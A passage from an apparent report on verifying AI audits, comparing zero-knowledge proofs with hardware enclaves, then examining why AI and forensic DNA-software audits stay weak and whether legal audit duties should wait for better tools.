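Some claims about these systems are hard to verify. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a start-up called Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the start-up has not named its proof system, so outsiders cannot examine its security claims.

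### The proof may concern a slightly different model

Language models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the last digits of the results can depend on the chip and on how many requests it is handling. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve prove the results of a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers.

The copy does not always agree with the original. Solberg found that the copy and the original of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's copy differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. On a general-knowledge quiz, two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.6 percentage points of their originals. A 1.6-point difference is small for a quiz but larger than the hiring software's pass mark of 1%. The company must either sell the whole-number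 copy or accept that the audit covered a similar model rather than the product itself.

Song proposes a method that avoids the copy. The company runs its normal model, commits to the intermediate results and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within a rounding tolerance. If half the steps are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks miss them all is 0.5<sup>105</sup>, which is negligible even after a huge number of attempts. If only a tenth are wrong, the same confidence requires 691 checks. Song's default settings use the one-half threshold, so a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to prove one response from a small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

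### A sealed computer inside the computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the machine's owner cannot read the enclave's memory or change the program inside it. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint data.

When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a "measurement", a hash of the software loaded into it. The hardware then signs the measurement with a secret key designed to be impossible to extract, producing an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the measurement with that of software they have inspected.

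Schnabl and colleagues use this to run an audit between two parties who don't trust each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The attestation covers both the software and the public key.
3. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test.
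4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, test program and test data, and publishes it in a public log. Then it shuts down.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the company never sees the test applications, so it could not train even its next version on them. A zero-knowledge proof cannot keep the applications secret from the company if the company computes the proof itself, because it has to feed them into its own software.

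In principle, the auditor's program could also use the weights inside the enclave, for instance to search for tiny changes to a CV that reverse the recommendation. The auditor could then run a white-box test without seeing the weights, which might ease some disputes over access. The company would still have to make sure the published result could not be used to leak parts of the model.

### The prototype and its price

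Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave could use only ordinary processors and had little memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per weight.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
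|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers in the general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The prices in the paper's table put the enclave's cost at about 48 times that of a graphics chip. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics chip, and the researchers expect an enclave on a suitable chip to cost as little as five times the normal price. Nvidia's H100 supports enclaves, but in 2025 one enclave could not span several H100s, which ruled out the largest models.

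Compression raises the same problem as the whole-number copy. An enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, and the researchers suggest that a company could then sell the full model based on the compressed model's audit. But the full model, which ran on the graphics chip, got 7.5 percentage points more answers right, so an audit of one is poor evidence about the other when the pass mark is strict.

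### When the hardware fails

An attestation can be trusted only if the hardware that signed it is secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks from 2021, 2024 and 2025 that used patterns in encrypted memory, malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its work) and manipulation of memory addresses. Because the measurement also covers the chip's built-in software, users can reject versions with known weaknesses. But when a new weakness is published, audits already signed on an affected version become doubtful, and the auditor may have to repeat them.

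Users also have to trust the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved measurements. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud, which would be awkward if Amazon's own model were under audit. Song objects that enclaves only move trust from the AI company to the chip vendor and don't extend to specialised AI chips such as Google's TPUs.

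Running the audit on several makes of enclave reduces the risk of a false result but increases the risk of leaking the model. Suppose each of three makes independently has a 5% chance of a secret weakness. An attacker can fake the result on all three only if all of them are weak, which has a chance of about 1 in 8,000, but can steal the model if any one of them is weak, which has a chance of 14%.

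### One audit, both methods

Suppose the auditor has 300 applications of 1,024 tokens each, about the length of a two-page CV, and the software answers each with one token. The table uses the speeds of FlashProve and of the Amazon prototype.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence shows | The committed model gives these 300 recommendations | The enclave ran this test on this model and got this result |
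| Who can check it | Anyone who has the applications, recommendations and proofs | Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's key |
| Who sees the weights | Only the company | Only the company |
| Who sees the test applications | The auditor, the company and everyone who checks the proofs | Only the auditor |
| Time and cost | About 46 minutes on one H100; 5.6 gigabytes of proofs | About 46 hours; $18 |
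| Assumptions | The cryptography is sound and the software that checks the proofs has no serious bugs | The manufacturer is honest, its keys are secret and nobody has broken the hardware |

The prototype had no graphics chip, so the times are weak evidence of which method is faster in general. If the researchers' estimate of a fivefold overhead is right, a modern enclave would be much cheaper than a proof. Processing the 300 applications with the prototype's smaller model on a graphics chip, without a proof or enclave, would cost 37 cents.

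Some proof systems, including the one South and colleagues used, depend on random numbers that several people generate together. If all of them secretly kept their shares, they could forge proofs, but one honest participant is enough to prevent this. FlashProve has a computer-checked proof that its design is secure, but its developers have only tested the programs that implement it.

I would choose between them by what has to stay secret.

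An auditor with a confidential test set needs a hardware enclave. A cryptographic proof is the better choice if the public must be able to check the result years later, whatever has happened to the hardware since.

### Linking a later answer to the audited model

An audit of version 4.2 is of little use to a rejected applicant if the employer was using a different model. With a commitment, the applicant can demand a proof that the audited model gives the disputed recommendation. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". The software gives its recommendation immediately, the employer keeps it with the application, and the company computes a proof only if someone challenges the result.

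This would have helped in the disputed credit refusal, where the host replaced its language model but kept the old name. If the host had published a commitment in March, the regulator could have demanded a proof that the committed model produced the logged income estimate. When an answer depends on chance, the proof must also cover the random choices. Sable's proof covers them by using a seed fixed in advance, but FlashProve's proof does not cover them.

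A later proof shows that the audited model can produce the answer, but not that it did so at the time. If a cheaper model gives the same recommendation, nobody will notice the substitution. Suppose the company secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of applicants, and its recommendations differ from the audited model's in a fifth of those cases. Then 2% of all recommendations would fail a challenge, and 150 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

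An enclave can provide the evidence immediately. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, every answer comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result. But the company has to run its product in enclaves permanently, and companies that rent a model may not have that option. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two services that host models for other companies, offers enclave-protected answers through its standard interface.

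### A valid proof of a bad test

Neither method improves the test itself. If the auditor collects only conventional CVs, or the recruiters misjudge some of them, the error rate will be misleading even if the evidence for it is valid.

South and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to do well on a known benchmark and then sell that same model, which would pass every check and still be bad. A company could also commit to many models and publish only the best result, unless it has to register each test before running it.

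The proof also does not cover the system around the model. It starts with the text that reaches the model, so it would not reveal that the text-extraction program had scrambled a two-column CV. An enclave could run that program too, but it could not show whether a recruiter read the recommendation before clicking "reject".

### What regulators can do with such evidence

Under the EU AI Act, a company could include a proof or an attestation in its technical documentation. No cited standard covers such evidence, so the authority would have to decide how much weight to give it.

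Work that connects these methods to regulation mostly describes what could happen. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future laws might encourage verifiable audits. Anthropic says proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI progress. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes that US banks prove their fair-lending figures to examiners without handing over the model or customer data, and it describes enclaves as the industry's main answer to that problem today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips still require research and development for regulatory use.

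*AI Identity* (2026) finds that no single standard for audit records and attestations has broad adoption. Before relying on cryptographic or hardware proofs, an authority would have to decide which proof systems and chips it trusts, who keeps the list of approved software, and whether a company must repeat its audits when someone breaks a proof system or chip they relied on.

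## Why auditing tools are still immature

Many tools exist for auditing AI systems, so a shortage of them does not explain weak audits. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023, counting anything people use for audits, including software, checklists, guidebooks and statements of principles. They also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, at 24 organisations including large technology companies, government agencies and newsrooms.

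### Many tools for a few tasks

The researchers sorted the tools by audit stage. The counts below add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding systems and harms to investigate | 43 | A public database of AI incidents |
| Choosing standards for the audit | 184 | A fairness checklist |
| Getting access through the system's operator | 12 | An interface for outside researchers |
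| Collecting data independently | 42 | Software that imitates users of a website |
| Measuring and explaining performance | 116 | A fairness toolkit |
| Communicating the results | 2 | A program that displays datasets |
| Campaigning for change | 13 | A forum for advocates who challenge benefit cuts |

Nearly half the tools help auditors choose standards, but only 8% of these contain code or data. Many are statements of principles rather than software an auditor can run. The researchers found no registry of audit reports and no tool for cleaning audit data, although one government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. They also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

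The inventory covers mostly English-language tools from Western organisations. It has since grown to 435 tools, according to Kun (2025) in *Can AI be Accountable?* Newer projects address some of the neglected stages. For *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people without developer access spent three weeks looking for and reporting harmful output from an image generator. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes AI assistants that invent test scenarios, detect failures and draft the audit report. *PASTA* (2026) reviews software that turns written rules into automatic checks.

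It is much less clear whether such tools improve audits. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications and found that most evaluations tested whether a tool was easy to use, and few tested whether it changed how developers build AI. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a follow-up to the inventory, adds that many evaluation methods work in only one language and do not account for the setting where people use the model.

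### DNA software that can pass without a pass mark

Forensic laboratories' audits show how little a testing standard can achieve. The laboratories have one for probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say 91 US laboratories use it.

An analyst enters the DNA readings, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The software returns a likelihood ratio:

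LR = P(readings | the suspect contributed) / P(readings | an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 10,000 means that the readings are 10,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

Each laboratory must test the software before using it on criminal cases. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these tests. One aim of the tests is to establish which types of DNA sample the software can handle. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratory's own tests had established.

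Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared ASB 018 with five audit reports on STRmix, completed between 2016 and 2024. They extracted every requirement from the standard and found that all five audits could count as compliant if each requirement was read as generously as possible. They then compared the audits with the standard's aims.

| Aim | Wording of the requirement | What the audits contained |
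|---|---|---|
| Test the analyst and the software together | Include "evaluating user input parameters" | Two audits measured errors using the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case |
| Judge results against limits set beforehand | "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Results described as "high" or "as expected", without a figure to compare them with |
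| Use realistic samples | Represent the range of samples the laboratory intends to analyse | No laboratory stated its range |
| Test enough samples | Perform "sufficient" studies | One audit tested precision on a single sample, another on eight |
| Restrict use where the software fails | No explicit requirement | No audit ruled out any type of sample because of observed failures |

An audit that gives DNA software the true number of contributors to a mixture can miss serious errors, because in real cases analysts have to estimate that number. In a New York audit that used analysts' estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some of the contributors.

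In tests by the Maryland State Police, the software wrongly pointed to as many as 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a mixture and missed as many as 16% of those who had. The laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected". At a rate of 1.3%, the software would wrongly point to about 13 of every 1,000 non-contributors compared with a mixture. A defence lawyer might consider that unacceptable, but the audit sets no limit for judging it. The audit also used only 17 five-person mixtures to measure these rates. Even if the software had made no errors on them, that would support only the claim that it goes wrong on fewer than about 16% of such mixtures.

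Jin and colleagues read the standard generously to show what it permits, and a real assessor might be stricter. They expect that around 100 such audit reports exist but could find only five. But three of those five audits predate the standard and could still pass under it, so laboratories apparently did not have to change much to comply.

### Testing components instead of systems

Leaving the analyst out of the test is an example of a wider problem. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together and how the system works with its users and other systems. They screened 4,259 documents gathered by late 2024 and kept 58.

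The parts of an AI system can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Suppose a hospital's records program exports patients' weights in pounds, and a dosing model reads them as kilograms. The program exports every weight correctly, and the model calculates the right dose for every weight it receives, but patients get more than twice the intended dose. Only a test of the whole system would reveal the mistake.

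Few audits measured how a system's parts fit together, even in a sample chosen for its attention to whole systems. About 10% checked whether connected parts were compatible, 9% whether anything was missing, and 7% whether someone had clear authority to oversee decisions. But 69% assessed technical performance, often of the model alone. One study, presented as an audit of AI systems that detect skin cancer, measured only the models' accuracy.

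Nearly two-thirds of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. The team searched mainly academic databases, so they will have missed audits that companies keep private. Their figures therefore describe published research better than commercial practice, but other auditors can adopt and criticise only published methods.

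### Is the science ready?

One explanation for these weaknesses is that nobody yet knows how to measure what the law requires. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that they doubted some common methods. SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, had the largest GitHub following of any performance tool in the inventory. Critics argue that such estimates are easy to misuse, yet official guidance often recommends them. Language models are even harder to test, because they are too large for mathematical proofs of robustness and many benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest.

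The DNA audits are strong evidence against immature science as a general explanation for weak audits. A laboratory can mix samples from five known people, run the software and count the errors, because it knows the right answer. The laboratories counted errors but did not decide beforehand how many would be too many. Car insurers can likewise compare predicted claims with actual ones in a spreadsheet. Immature science explains the weakness of audits of general-purpose language models much better than that of audits of narrow systems.

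### Does the law ask for anything measurable?

Auditors also complain that laws and standards set aims without giving criteria for meeting them. One auditor from a civil society group told Ojewale and colleagues that the spread of audit language into policy made people in the group nervous, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Verma and colleagues write that AI regulations rely on abstract principles that organisations and auditors cannot easily put into practice. Providers in Europe face this difficulty because the standards there are late. In ASB 018, wording such as "address" lets a laboratory comply with very little testing.

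Even a precise rule may not produce useful audits. New York City prescribed a formula for auditing hiring software, but enforcement was weak and employers could decide whether the law applied to them.

A standard can be demanding without imposing one threshold on everyone. Jin and colleagues suggest that ASB 018 could require each laboratory to define acceptable performance precisely enough that a test could show the software falls short. For example, a laboratory might write that it will not use the software on five-person mixtures if more than 1% of non-contributors get a ratio above 1,000. Writing such a rule requires no new science, so the standard's vague wording suggests that the people who write and use it value flexibility, which helps a laboratory with unusual cases but also protects one with poor results.

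### Access, skills and the accountants

Outside auditors often cannot get the data they need, which was among the most common complaints Ojewale and colleagues heard. Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for data that auditors relied on, and in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with the help of volunteers. Some auditors feared prosecution under US computer-crime law if they collected data in violation of a website's terms of service. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the audits they reviewed took an internal approach, and they think limited access may be part of the reason.

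But access alone does not produce a rigorous audit. It did not for the DNA laboratories, which could run STRmix as often as they liked. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access can be "a trap", because the company controls what the visitor sees, while the outputs show what happens to people. Trade secrets do not make access impossible either. Davis and colleagues point out that auditors of medical devices and company IT systems routinely get it.

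A shortage of skills should be easier to fix, and accounting firms are entering the field. In March 2023 the IDW, the institute that sets Germany's auditing standards, issued PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems. Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024) explains that the auditor assesses ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The audit focuses on the company's description of its system and its management's explanations. The auditor's report follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements.

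About 60% of German audit firms now have an AI competence centre, according to Alkan (2026). WPK's *Questions and Answers on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Audit Firms* (2025), guidance from the German chamber of public accountants, calls for only a basic understanding of AI and advises auditors without the necessary expertise to call in specialists if a client's AI affects its accounts. The chamber also expects working papers to show who carried out which procedure, by what means and with what result, so that a third party can follow the work. The DNA reports often lacked the detail needed to do this.

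Accountants mainly bring discipline in gathering and recording evidence. They still need a criterion, because confirming a company's stated error rate does not show whether that rate is acceptable. EY sells AI assessments, and its *AI assessments* (2025) lists ambiguous terms, poorly defined criteria and the need for qualified people among the obstacles.

Many companies are not ready to be audited either. Alkan reports a survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton advises companies on AI governance, so it benefits when they worry about it. The survey also measured confidence, so some of those companies might pass.

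### Who gains from a demanding audit?

The remaining explanation is that the organisations paying for audits have little reason to want strict ones. A forensic laboratory, for example, wants courts to accept its evidence. If it reports that its software is unreliable for DNA mixtures from five people, defence lawyers can use that limit to exclude its results. If it complies with the standard without setting a limit, it can still tell the judge that it complied. In one federal case, the court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

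Outside auditors face a similar pressure because the company decides who gets access. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually admit only people "who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. An employer in New York that publishes a low impact ratio also gives rejected applicants evidence to use against the employer.

A company can pay for a test of its own product and still want the test to be demanding, as Kun's example of networking equipment shows. Manufacturers pay a laboratory at the University of New Hampshire to check that their products work with other companies' devices, because customers will not buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that fails to connect to their laptops. Companies have this incentive when buyers notice failures quickly and can go elsewhere. A rejected job applicant or a defendant cannot quickly notice that an AI system has failed, or choose a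 different one.

Some forensic laboratories also ran harder tests than their interests would suggest. The Colorado and Maryland laboratories deliberately tested mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are more likely to produce false positives because relatives share much of their DNA. Professional pride or fear of embarrassment in court may sometimes outweigh the advantages of an easy test.

Incentives explain the DNA audits better than a lack of workable methods, access or specialist staff, because the laboratories had all three. Incentives also help to explain why vague wording survives. But none of the three studies compared audits by who paid for them, so the role of incentives is an inference from a few cases. For general-purpose language models, the measurement problems would remain even if every company wanted a strict audit.

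### Should duties wait for better tools?

Delaying legal duties until researchers have better auditing methods makes sense if the science is the main obstacle, but if the main problem is a lack of incentives, a delay removes one of the few reasons to develop those methods.

The argument for waiting to require audits is that a bad audit can do harm. Researchers use the term "audit washing" for audits that give an inadequate system undeserved credibility. If a company has to buy an audit before anyone knows how to do it properly, it may pay for a meaningless certificate that the public may trust. The EU partly accepted this argument when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems because the standards were late.

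Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* disagrees, arguing that auditors should not let unclear standards keep them out of AI, because they can already try to make a system fail and apply their general IT audit experience. Kun argues that companies in other industries accept testing because of market pressure and legal duty, and considers both too weak for today's AI products. On that view, a company that faces neither has little reason to pay for better tools.

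The history of financial auditing suggests that regulation can come before detailed auditing standards. Germany's second-largest insurance company collapsed in the summer of 1929. An emergency ordinance of September 1931 then introduced rules on companies' annual accounts and their audit, according to *Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer in Deutschland* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The institute was founded in the same period, and the detailed standards that German auditors use today came later.

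The main association of German book auditors, though, already had 853 members in 1929, and companies kept their accounts in a common unit, money. Hiring software is comparable, because auditors can count wrongful rejections once recruiters have judged a sample of applications. A general-purpose chatbot has no such common unit, so the German precedent is less relevant to it.

Aviation has a mature audit system, but it can still fail. Davis and colleagues trace audits of how an aircraft's parts work together back to the 1960s. These audits are now mandatory for all aircraft and require independent auditors, a recognised standard and, where the whole system could fail, tests of the whole system. Yet two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to deal with the resulting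 errors. Audits have to cover changes to existing products as well as new products, which matters even more for AI systems that providers update every few weeks.

The DNA software first appeared in a US courtroom in 2009, and the standard followed 11 years later. The standard was not demanding despite those years of use, which weakens the case for waiting. It also did not lead to demanding audits, so a requirement to test is not enough on its own.

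The judges who excluded results had an effect because they could refuse evidence that went beyond what the laboratory had tested. Lawmakers can reasonably require audits before the tools are mature if errors can be counted and someone has the power to reject a poor audit. Jin and colleagues want defence lawyers to help write forensic standards because those lawyers have strong reason to look for loopholes. For hiring software, lawmakers could give that role to groups that represent applicants, and require the provider to file its pass mark and test plan with the regulator before testing.
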